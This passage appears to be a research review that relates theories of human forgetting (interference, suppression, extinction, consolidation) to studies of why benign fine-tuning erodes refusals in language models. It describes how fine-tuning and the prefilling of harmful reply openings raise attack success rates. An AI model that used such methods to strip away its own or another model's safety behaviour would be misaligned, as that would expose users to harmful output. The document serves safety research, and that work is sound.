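If the training steps are small, adding up the overlap at each step will reproduce the loss of refusals almost exactly. This agreement is no evidence for interference theory, because it would appear whatever caused the overlap, even if the most damaging data had nothing in common with harmful requests that a person could recognise. Calculating the overlap at step 500 also requires training the model for 500 steps, and by then it is easier to ask the model a harmful question and see whether it refuses.

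Measuring the gradients once, before training, avoids the circularity, but for long runs it produces the near-zero correlations that Jin and Ren found. In Guo and colleagues' short runs, it separated more damaging examples from less damaging ones but left most of the damage unexplained.

Similarity between internal representations is a less circular predictor, since no equation forces it to match forgetting. But researchers can calculate it in many ways, depending on which layer and text position they choose, whether they include the answer, and how they average over examples. Roh and colleagues compared several measures in three models, and one measure would have ranked first in each model even if similarity played no part. The effect in Kimi-Audio is too large for this to be the whole explanation, but they identified the best measure only after seeing the damage.

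Hawkins and colleagues' analysis of internal activity has a similar weakness. They measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest rises in attack success. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, small shifts went with more refusals, and in Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 0.6B there was no consistent relationship. A rule based only on the Llama models would therefore fail in the other two families. The shift measures movement rather than overlap, but an overlap measure developed on one family could fail in the same way.

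### What an advance measure would need

In experiments with word pairs, researchers created the cue overlap themselves, so they did not have to measure it. Barnes and Underwood, for example, printed the same syllables in both of their lists. Lyu and colleagues did the same with prompt templates, which may be one reason why their results are the clearest support for cue overlap in language models. Most differences between fine-tuning datasets were not controlled in this way, so the overlap of a dataset such as Alpaca or a set of maths problems has to be measured.

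An independent measure of cue overlap would use only the original model, the new data and the harmful test requests, all of which exist before fine-tuning. Researchers would settle every choice, such as the layer and averaging method, on one group of models, then apply the measure unchanged to others. If meaning matters in one audio model and sound in another, they would need a rule for choosing between them based on the model's design, before training it. They would also have to measure conflict between the responses separately.

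The measure would then have to predict more than which datasets are damaging and which refusals are fragile, because Jin and Ren's simple rule already predicts both without measuring cue overlap. To test this, researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on different datasets and test each copy on several groups of harmful requests. For each pairing of dataset and request group, they would estimate the loss of refusals from the dataset's average damage and the group's average fragility, subtract that estimate from the observed loss, and check whether cue overlap predicts the difference.

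Lyu and colleagues' templates already form a grid of this kind. For the plain chat template and the one with a safety prompt, the attack success rates add up to 29.1 per cent in the two matched combinations and 7.9 per cent in the two mismatched ones. For English and Hindi in Llama 3.2 1B, the mismatched sum is almost certainly the larger one. A useful measure of cue overlap would have to predict both results from the models before fine-tuning.

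## Why are memorised passages a poor guide to refusals?

A language model can sometimes continue a passage from its training data word for word when given the opening, an ability called verbatim memorisation. The opening is the cue and the continuation is the response, so researchers know the cue exactly, as Barnes and Underwood did with word pairs. If refusals behaved like memorised passages, researchers could work out the rules of forgetting on passages and apply them to refusals.

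### Scoring a passage token by token

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. To test whether a model has memorised a passage of its training text, researchers give it the first part and compare its continuation with the second. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that both parts are commonly 50 tokens long and that most studies count only an exact match. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a version in which the model picks its most probable token at every step.

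A short match between a model's output and its training text is weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a fluent model can write "two cups on the table" without having memorised it. Cooper also distinguishes memorisation, which concerns the model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. A model may store a passage that it never reproduces, much as a person may still have the word NORTH in memory and fail to recall it.

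Exact matching is all or nothing, so many researchers score probabilities instead:

score = log p(token 1 | opening) + log p(token 2 | opening and token 1) + …

If each of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the chance of the whole continuation is 0.99³², or 72 per cent. If training lowers each probability to 0.97, the chance drops to 38 per cent, although no single token has changed much. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, counted a 32-token continuation as extractable if its score was above −16, which is an average probability of about 0.61 per token.

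A memorised passage resembles Melton and Irwin's serial lists at the level of tokens, since each token becomes part of the cue for the next. As a whole, it is the purest A-B pair a language model offers, with the opening as cue A and the continuation as response B. The test repeats the opening exactly as it appeared in training, so the model doesn't have to generalise to new cues, and no judge is needed to score the output. Later training seldom supplies an A-C pair, because few documents repeat a long opening and then continue it differently. On the strictest reading of interference theory, memorised passages should therefore last.

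### Which passages a model forgets

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 128 passages through the training of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies along the way. The finished model could continue 64 of the passages exactly, for 32 tokens from a 32-token opening. Half of these 64 had appeared more than five times in the training data, and half had appeared five times or fewer. The other 64 passages were controls with the same split. For each saved copy, the researchers calculated how a training step would change the loss on each passage:

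change in loss = −(passage's sensitivity) × (size of update) × (cosine of the angle between them)

This is the gradient form of the update equation again, with the dot product split into two lengths and the cosine of an angle. When the cosine is negative, the update makes the passage less probable.

From about step 256 until the end of training, updates from the rest of the training data had an increasingly negative cosine with the heavily repeated passages. For the rare passages, the cosine stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues infer that the model constantly overwrites repeated passages and relearns them from further copies, while other data barely affect the rare ones. A repeated passage should therefore fade once the copies stop. Perhaps repeated text, such as a standard notice, opens with phrases that other documents continue differently, which would create an A-B, A-C design within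 the training data, but the researchers did not test this.

Eichin and colleagues also chose only rare passages that the finished model could still reproduce, so the group excluded any that other data had erased. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which texts to insert into the training data and how often. When they inserted texts in only one phase of training, the models could forget them.

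A language model can retain a trace of a document after training on it only once. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how fast this trace fades. They repeated a late stage of training for the open model OLMo 2 1B with extra documents inserted, using the official run without them as a control, and measured how much more probable each document had become than a similar one they had left out. After 1,000 to 2,000 further training steps, 68 per cent of the peak effect remained, and after 12,000 to 16,000 steps, 19 per cent remained.

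Post-training did much less damage. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average effect to 70 per cent of its value at the end of the earlier stage, but the effect recovered to 90 per cent after preference optimisation and was 89 per cent after reinforcement learning. Cue overlap could explain this, since web documents resemble other documents more than they resemble conversations with an assistant. But the stages also differed in many other ways, and the effects on individual documents changed more than the average did, with a correlation of only 0.32 between their values before and after post-training. Banaei and colleagues also measured slight changes in probability, which fall far short of word-for-word recall.

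Training can also destroy verbatim recall without deliberately repeating the openings of passages. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, fine-tuned Pythia models on text that the models had generated from only the marker that opens a document. Exact recall of memorised text fell by more than 95 per cent, while scores on tests of ability held steady or improved. *Forgetting in Language Models* used the same kind of text to protect a model's abilities. Because training on such text can erase memorised passages while preserving skills, a developer who saw passages disappear could not conclude that refusals had gone too.

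### Long openings and short ones

Satvaty and colleagues asked whether recall depends on the text that comes before the opening. They tested three chat models on about 50,000 passages of web text, with no preceding text, with a related document and with an unrelated one. For each pair of conditions, they divided the number of passages extractable in both by the number extractable in either. A value of 1 means the context did not change which passages the model could recall.

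The value for no context against a related document was between 0.68 and 0.73 with 32-token openings, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 128-token openings. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the −16 threshold. Context could also help. Given the first 32 tokens of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 scored −21.2 for the next lines without context and −8.8 after a document that included a discussion of words for people who love silence.

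A long opening identifies the passage almost by itself, so the context adds little. Many harmful requests are only a sentence long, so refusals may be closer to passages recalled from short openings. Lyu and colleagues found that refusals could depend heavily on the template, but they changed the context between fine-tuning and test. Satvaty and colleagues changed it only at the test, so their results show how context affects recall but not whether it protects a memory from later learning.

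The prompt template had a larger effect than any document. When Satvaty and colleagues put the opening of a passage in the user's turn and scored the continuation as the assistant's reply, measured recall dropped sharply in every model and at every length. The assistant marker is part of the cue for a refusal, but it interrupts the cue for a memorised passage because the training text had no such marker between the two halves.

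### How a refusal differs

A memorised passage has one cue, its opening, whereas a model has to refuse an open-ended range of harmful requests, most of them new to it. The cue-overlap prediction for a passage therefore concerns only that cue, and the same fine-tuning data could disrupt recall of one passage but not another. Almost any set of instructions shares something with many harmful requests, so the loss of refusals should be broader. Recovery should be broader too. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals across Guo and colleagues' whole test set, but relearning one passage should not restore others.

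There is already some evidence against that last expectation. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other chat models to expand plot summaries into prose. After training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, with the longest unbroken stretch running to at least 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had copied no more than 26 words in a row. Cooper accepts the long stretches as genuine but rejects the headline figure, that models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books, because it counts five-word matches and the summaries may reveal some of the original wording.

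Memorised passages can also be lost together. When Eichin and colleagues disabled one attention head, a small part of the attention component, in the first layer of a Pythia model with a billion weights, only 6 of the 64 memorised passages could still be extracted. The passages seem to share some of the recall mechanism, so they are less isolated than their separate openings suggest.

A second difference is what the model has to recognise. For a passage, exact wording matters a lot. When Banaei and colleagues trained on papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and tested on text from the PDFs of the same papers, only about 35 per cent of the effect carried over. A refusal requires a judgement that the request is harmful, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that safety training works as an implicit yes-or-no classification. Shared wording should therefore predict the loss of passages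 better than the loss of refusals, where similar meaning should matter more, so an overlap measure tuned on passages could fail on refusals. Meaning can matter for passages too, since Liu and colleagues elicited long ones with plot summaries.

A model must reproduce a passage's exact words to recall it, so writing "start" instead of "begin" counts as a failure. But it can refuse in many different words, such as "I can't help with that" or "I won't assist with this". On Osgood's surface, a new response interferes less with an old one the more similar the two are. Fine-tuning that changes a model's style, such as training it to write tersely, conflicts with every memorised passage in a different style but with few refusals. Interference theory therefore predicts that such data will damage recall of passages more than refusals.

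Finally, memorised passages and refusals are scored differently. A passage's log-probability can fall by any amount, so researchers can check whether the loss is proportional to overlap. Attack success rates can fail to show refusals weakening gradually, so a proportional loss could look sudden. The margin that Guo and colleagues calculated between refusal words and compliance words compares more fairly with the passage score.

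### The first few tokens of a reply

Refusals look much more like memorised phrases if only their openings matter. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that this was largely true of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

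They also compared the chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p(chat) × log(p(chat) ÷ p(base))

The divergence between the two models is zero when they give every token the same probability. It was far higher at the first few tokens of a reply than later on, so safety training had mainly changed how a reply begins. Llama 2-Chat produced harmful content 51.5 per cent of the time when given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer to continue.

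This account also suggests how harmless data could damage refusals. A chat model gives a high probability to opening a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many datasets have no such opening. Their first tokens therefore produce large errors and weight changes, which Qi and colleagues suspect also disturb the openings of refusals. In their tests, ten steps of training on SAMSum's conversation summaries raised attack success from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5 per cent. Because the new data also make "Sure" less likely, the damage, if they are right, isn't simply a shift in probability from "I cannot" to "Sure".

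The remedy combined a penalty on changes to the first five tokens of the reply with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten steps. The table shows the separate effects of the penalty and the warm-up on attack success rates (in per cent) for Llama 2-Chat.

| Training method | SAMSum | Database queries | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 15.4 | 88.9 |
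| Warm-up only | 3.8 | 3.3 | 89.4 |
| Penalty only | 23.1 | 2.0 | 29.1 |
| Penalty and warm-up | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Protecting the first tokens clearly helped against harmful examples. On the benign datasets, a gentle start worked almost as well as the full method, and on SAMSum the penalty did not help without a gentle start. The benign results are therefore better evidence that large early steps cause the damage, as Kim and colleagues' work on training settings would suggest, than that the first five tokens have a special role.

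*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) later gave the few-tokens account a theoretical basis by deriving the same pattern from the base model's ability to continue any sufficiently long opening. This ability leaves safety training little to change at later positions. But the pattern depends on how developers train the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding, and in that model the effect of training spreads across the whole assessment. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that the evidence comes from selected models and settings.

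A model still recognises harm past the point in a reply where a refusal phrase would appear. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting the assistant marker partway through a reply and reading the model's internal activity there. It found that harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart the further the reply had gone.

The few-tokens account therefore removes about half of the contrast with memorised passages. If nearly every refusal opens with "I cannot", the response is close to a fixed string, and researchers can measure its probability directly. The cue still differs as much as before from that of a memorised passage, because the model has to produce the same two words after thousands of dissimilar harmful requests but not after harmless ones.

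### One fine-tuning set, two memories

Suppose a chat model can continue an old novel from its opening lines and also refuses to help forge a prescription. A developer fine-tunes it on 100 everyday instructions with helpful answers. The novel's opening lines contain no template or instruction, so they overlap little with the new inputs, and the model should still be able to continue the novel. But the forgery request shares a template and phrasing with the new inputs, so the refusal should weaken.

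If fine-tuning on the instructions weakened the refusal but not the memorised passage, the same rule could still govern both, because cue overlap predicts both outcomes. To test this, the developer needs a second fine-tuning set, such as 100 extracts from other old novels with no template. If the same rule applies, the instructions should remove more refusals and the novels should remove more passages. Equal overlap should also cause the same proportional loss of refusals and passages. If refusals faded after both sets and passages after neither, a common rule would be hard to defend.

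Comparing memorised passages with refusals is fair only if the model learned both at the same stage. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo 2 forgot instruction examples less when they were already familiar from pre-training. This would favour a novel memorised in pre-training over refusals learned later. Researchers could instead teach new passages and refusals together in post-training and score both by log-probability. They would have to test each in the format the model learned it in, because a chat template lowers recall of ordinary text.

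In existing chat models, fine-tuning may even strengthen recall of memorised passages while weakening refusals. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a great deal of book text and the chat version almost none, but fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami's novels brought most of it back. Chat training had acted like a second list that blocked recall of the first, and fine-tuning weakened that block. The same process could weaken refusals. The recovery of recall may depend on the fine-tuning material, however, because machine-written stories brought back almost no long passages.

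None of these studies was designed to measure both verbatim recall and the refusal of harmful requests in the same model. Liu and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning safety-trained models on a harmless task, but they scored only copying. Giving the same models a standard set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning would provide the missing data on refusals.

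## Does another account of human forgetting fit better?

Word-pair experiments produced several results that cue overlap could not easily explain, and by the early 1970s these had led psychologists to other accounts of forgetting. Applied to language models, those accounts make different predictions about when harmless training removes refusals, and some of them fit the evidence better.

### Forgetting without shared cues

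The A-B, A-C design does not measure forgetting that is unrelated to shared cues, because the control group also learns a second list. Suppose people recall 90 per cent of a first list after a rest, 75 per cent after learning unrelated pairs, and 50 per cent after learning new responses to the old cues. Comparing only the last two groups shows a loss of 25 points and leaves out the 15 points that any second list would have caused.

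Müller and Pilzecker could detect this general loss because they compared new learning with rest, and they found that describing paintings was enough to produce it. Others found less of it. In a 1913 study that MacLeod mentions, DeCamp had people do multiplications after studying nonsense syllables and concluded that retroactive interference was fairly unimportant.

Most fine-tuning studies resemble the comparison with rest because they test a model before and after training, so the rise in attack success includes whatever damage any training would have done. Lyu and colleagues' mismatched templates are closer to a D-E control. In plain chat, they caused about half as much loss of refusals as the matching template, but under the safety prompt they caused almost none. General damage may therefore account for a large share of lost refusals in some conditions and hardly any in others.

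### Recalling both responses

If DAMP displaces NORTH, people who recall DAMP should be less likely to recall NORTH. Greeno, James and Dapolito (1971), in *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates*, looked for this trade-off in tests that asked for both responses to each cue. Without a trade-off, the two responses are independent:

chance of recalling both = chance of recalling the old one × chance of recalling the new one

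In one of DaPolito's experiments, 36 students studied pictures paired with numbers, and some of the pictures appeared again with a different number. Students recalled the first number for 53 per cent of these pictures and the second for 34 per cent. If recall of one number was independent of recall of the other, students would be expected to recall both for 18 per cent of the pictures, and they recalled both for 20 per cent.

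DaPolito then varied the strength of the older response by showing the original pair once, twice or three times, this time with short words as cues. Recall of the first number rose from 49 to 82 per cent, but recall of the second stayed between 29 and 32 per cent. Students recalled 48 per cent of comparable numbers whose cue had no earlier partner. An older response therefore reduced recall of the newer one, but strengthening the older response did not reduce it further.

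Greeno and colleagues collected 25 tests of independence from several researchers' experiments, and the results varied about as much as expected by chance. Martin also found independent recall in 1971. These findings are hard to explain by unlearning, because if the old link has to weaken before a new one can form, people should have lost the old response most often where they learned the new one best.

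The argument has gaps, though. DaPolito found no retroactive interference in these experiments, so they show only how old learning affects new learning. Some of the other tests did come from experiments with more retroactive interference. Differences between cues could also hide a tendency for one response to displace the other, because easy cues may bring back both.

Postman and Underwood reviewed the dispute in 1973 and, as MacLeod reports, saw no reason to "abandon abruptly" the idea of unlearning. Mensink and Raaijmakers later showed that a competition model without unlearning can also produce independent recall. In their model, a person asked for both responses starts a new round of searches after finding one, so finding DAMP doesn't reduce the number of attempts to find NORTH.

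A language model can't open the same reply with both a refusal and a helpful answer, so this test has no direct counterpart. A researcher could instead compare how fine-tuning changes the scores that refusal words and compliance words get before the model turns those scores into probabilities. If the refusal score falls most on the requests where the compliance score rises most, the new response is probably replacing the old one. If the two changes are unrelated, request-by-request replacement is a poor description of the effect of fine-tuning.

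### Suppressing a whole set of responses

Postman, Stark and Fraser proposed in 1968 that people learning a second list suppress first-list responses as a set, because they need only second-list words and do better by holding back all the others. The suppression lasts for a while after learning ends, so people struggle to produce first-list words, whatever the cue. It then fades, and the words become available again.

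In *Inhibition as an Essential and Contentious Concept in Memory*, Bjork cites the timing of interference as evidence for this account. Soon after people learn two lists, the second harms recall of the first more than vice versa. After a long delay, the first list does more harm, as expected if people had suppressed it and it then recovered.

Changing the test provides another kind of evidence. In an experiment from James's 1968 dissertation, groups of 18 people learned ten pairs of adjectives perfectly and then learned a second list. They took four tests in the order shown. The figures are percentages of first-list responses.

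| Test | Second list: old cues, new responses | Second list: all new |
|---|---|---|
| Write all the responses learned for each cue | 57 | 88 |
| Complete each response from two of its letters | 72 | 89 |
| Write the first-list response to each cue | 70 | 93 |
| Match first-list responses to their cues | 94 | 97 |

The difference between the groups was 31 points on the first test and 3 points on the last. People who seemed to have forgotten much of the list could pair nearly all the words correctly when they were shown the words. Greeno and colleagues judged the improvement too large for guessing to explain, although guessing by elimination helps on a matching test and the earlier tests gave people practice.

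They still rejected response-set suppression. People who had learned new responses to the old cues missed 77 words on the first test and produced 44 of them when shown two letters. When tested again with only the cue, they missed 26 of those 44. If the words had only been unavailable, having just produced them should have helped more. DaPolito also found interference when old and new pairs were mixed together in one sequence, so people had no separate first set to suppress. According to MacLeod, Postman never specified how suppression works, and Anderson and Bower argued in 1972 that the lists' different contexts explained the results better.

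Greeno and colleagues suggested that people organise a list's cues into a plan for retrieving its responses. A second list with the same cues requires a new plan, which suppresses the old one. In this account, shared cues still cause the forgetting, but they affect the list as a whole, so whether a person forgets one pair need not depend on how well they learned its replacement.

By inference from the human work, the counterpart in a language model would be a general shift towards answering. Refusals fit this idea better than ten unrelated adjectives do, because they share a purpose and often their opening words. In the *DataShield* study, benign fine-tuning moved the model's representations of harmful requests along its direction for compliance but hardly moved them along its direction for harm. Such a shift would weaken all refusals, and the weakest would fail first. It would also explain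 why Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened most for the same categories of request after training on different datasets.

A pure version of this account can't be right, because the training inputs sometimes matter a great deal. Kimi-Audio, for example, lost far more refusals after training on harmless questions close in meaning to the harmful ones than after training on random ones. A general shift also doesn't explain why refusals survive under a safety prompt that was absent from the fine-tuning data. Adding that the prompt selects which set of responses is available would make the suppression depend on a cue, so it would no longer be general.

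### Extinction and renewal

An animal that has learned to expect something after a signal will stop responding if the signal keeps coming alone. Psychologists call this extinction. Pavlov thought the animal learns to inhibit its response, while Guthrie thought it learns a different response to the same signal. Guthrie's account closely resembles retroactive interference.

In a typical experiment on renewal, a rat learns in one chamber that a tone comes before a shock, and freezes when it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock in a second chamber until the rat stops freezing. When the rat returns to the first chamber, the tone makes it freeze again. The psychologist Mark Bouton argued that the second thing an animal learns about a signal depends more on context than the first does. Bjork cites Bouton and Rescorla for the conclusion that new associations don't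 destroy old ones, and notes that fears commonly return after treatment for phobias.

One inference from Bouton's work is that refusal could be a language model's original response, and answering the response it learned second, during fine-tuning. Renewal then predicts that refusals will return when the fine-tuning template is gone, as many did under Lyu and colleagues' safety prompt. Cue overlap predicts the same thing, so the result doesn't favour renewal.

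Alternatively, the original response could be the habit of continuing any text, which a model acquires in pre-training. Safety training would then resemble extinction, inhibiting that habit, and refusals should be weakest in contexts unlike those of safety training, even before fine-tuning. Llama 2-Chat, before fine-tuning, did answer harmful requests more often in plain text than in plain chat. Benign fine-tuning would remove refusals by disturbing the inhibition, much as an unexpected noise could bring back a response that Pavlov had extinguished.

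Unlike cue overlap, renewal predicts that the order of training affects which habit carries over better to a new context. To test this, a researcher could train one copy of a base model to refuse a class of requests and then to answer them, and train another copy in the reverse order, using one template for the first stage and another for the second. If Bouton's rule holds for models, whichever habit each copy learned first should carry over better to a third template.

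### Do models spring back towards pre-training?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity. Their reasoning starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size that compresses several datasets together gives most of its capacity to the largest.

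They then ask what happens when someone adds a small third dataset to a very large one (pre-training) and a much smaller one (safety training). The model fits both of the earlier datasets worse, at rates that depend on their sizes:

loss of fit to safety data ÷ loss of fit to pre-training data ≈ size of pre-training data ÷ size of safety data

If the pre-training data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring, which represents the safety data, stretches further.

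This derivation assumes that the datasets are distinct and independent, so it does not include cue overlap. It also treats the model as trained on all three datasets together, which leaves out the order of training. The result may explain why safety is more fragile than general knowledge, but not why maths problems removed so many more refusals than film reviews did.

Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment, one of which tested whether models resist new training. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on Alpaca, on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite false answers) or on safe replies, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and earlier copies on later ones'. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later copy was trained on the earlier copy's answers.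 For Llama 2 7B trained on safe replies, the loss was 0.273 when the second copy was trained on the first copy's answers and 0.281 when the first was trained on the second's.

Many of the differences were about that small, and one was 0.0002. The two directions also used different answers as training data. If the earlier copies' answers were more predictable, training backwards would give a lower loss even without any pull towards pre-training.

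In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores dropped faster and ended lower. The drop then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its pre-trained behaviour. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The early drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

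This is the closest result in language models to the return of an extinguished response, but the link to extinction is again an inference, and the unsafe replies directly trained the opposite behaviour. The evidence from benign data is mixed. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama 3.1 model answered more harmful requests with 256 extra safety examples than with none. That looks like elasticity, but the model answered the fewest harmful requests with 10,000 extra safety examples. Hsiung and colleagues also found that models trained on 5,000 safety examples kept more refusals than models trained on 1,000.

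### Disrupted consolidation

Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, argues that the A-B, A-C design may mainly explain forgetting in the laboratory. In everyday life, people forget a great deal even though they seldom learn a new response to exactly the same cue. Wixted returns to Müller and Pilzecker's idea that a new memory needs time to consolidate. Until it has consolidated, forming any other memory can damage it, however dissimilar the material.

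In 1967, Ekstrand had people learn an A-B list and an A-C list, then either sleep or stay awake for eight hours. Those who slept remembered both lists better. This is evidence against the idea that the lists mainly harmed each other by competing, because a stronger memory of one should then have made the other harder to recall. Alcohol and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can also improve memory for a list learned shortly beforehand. Wixted attributes this to the drugs preventing new memories from forming.

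The effect of a brain injury on a memory similarly depends on the memory's age. People whose injury stops them from forming new memories often also lose memories from before the injury, especially the most recent ones. Wixted also connects consolidation to long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between brain cells. New potentiation can interfere with earlier potentiation.

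A language model's weights don't change between training runs, so refusals can't settle with time the way memories do in this account. The account does fit one pattern: safety training comes late, and later training damages it more than it damages knowledge from pre-training. But pre-training also uses far more data, which could explain why that knowledge is more durable without any effect of age.

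Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the restraint on important weights that Alssum and colleagues tested, is a remedy based on the idea of consolidation. A developer has to add the protection that a brain would supply by itself, and EWC saved only some of the refusals after training on maths problems. The random drift that Luo and colleagues measured is a closer match to interference from unrelated activity, since it continued without any push against the old responses, but it did not depend on how much time had passed.

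### What each account predicts

Each cell of the table gives a prediction for fine-tuned models, followed by the relevant result.

| Account | Unrelated data | A changed template | Relearning | Older behaviour that returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue overlap | Little loss; random subsets sometimes did as much damage as similar ones | Refusals survive; many did under a safety prompt | Fast if answering only outcompeted refusal; ten examples were enough | None, because the new response takes over; some models gave one-letter replies after one-letter training |
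| Response-set suppression | Loss if the answers comply; even low-conflict instructions removed many refusals | Refusals stay lost; many survived under a safety prompt | Fast for every topic; one example restored refusals broadly | All refusals, once suppression ends; untested |
| Extinction and renewal | Loss after any disturbance; the amount differed tenfold between tasks | Refusals return; many did under a safety prompt | Fast; ten examples were enough | The habit of continuing text; untested with benign data |
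| Disrupted consolidation | Loss that shrinks as refusals age; untested | Refusals stay lost; many survived under a safety prompt | Slow; ten examples were enough | Old learning outlasts new; knowledge outlasted refusals but had far more training |

McCloskey and Cohen compared forgetting in small neural networks to retroactive interference, and Alssum and colleagues applied the resulting idea of catastrophic forgetting to refusals. The predictions for response-set suppression, renewal and natural consolidation are inferences from research on people and animals.

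The relearning results are the least useful for telling the accounts apart. Fast recovery seems to count against consolidation, but refusing may just be easy to teach. The template results favour cue overlap and renewal over the other two accounts, at least for safety prompts. Cue overlap is the weakest explanation of the damage from unrelated data, and a general shift towards answering explains more of it.

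Researchers could test suppression's prediction about refusals returning by stopping training on helpful answers and continuing with plain text that contains neither answers nor refusals. Cue overlap would not easily explain a return of refusals across all topics. They could test consolidation by inserting different amounts of such text between safety training and benign fine-tuning. This would measure the age of the safety training in training steps, since time alone does not change a model, but the inserted text might itself cause damage.

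The last column offers the clearest way to tell interference from extinction. When DAMP displaces NORTH, the wrong answer comes from the second list, whereas an extinguished response that returns was learned before the extinction. The one-letter replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw after training on multiple-choice questions clearly came from that training. After training on everyday instructions, the source is harder to identify, because a helpful answer could come from the new training or from an older habit. To separate the two, a researcher could fine-tune a model on harmless requests answered in rhyme and then give it harmful ones. Rhyming answers would point to interference, while ordinary prose like the base model's would suggest that the older habit had returned.
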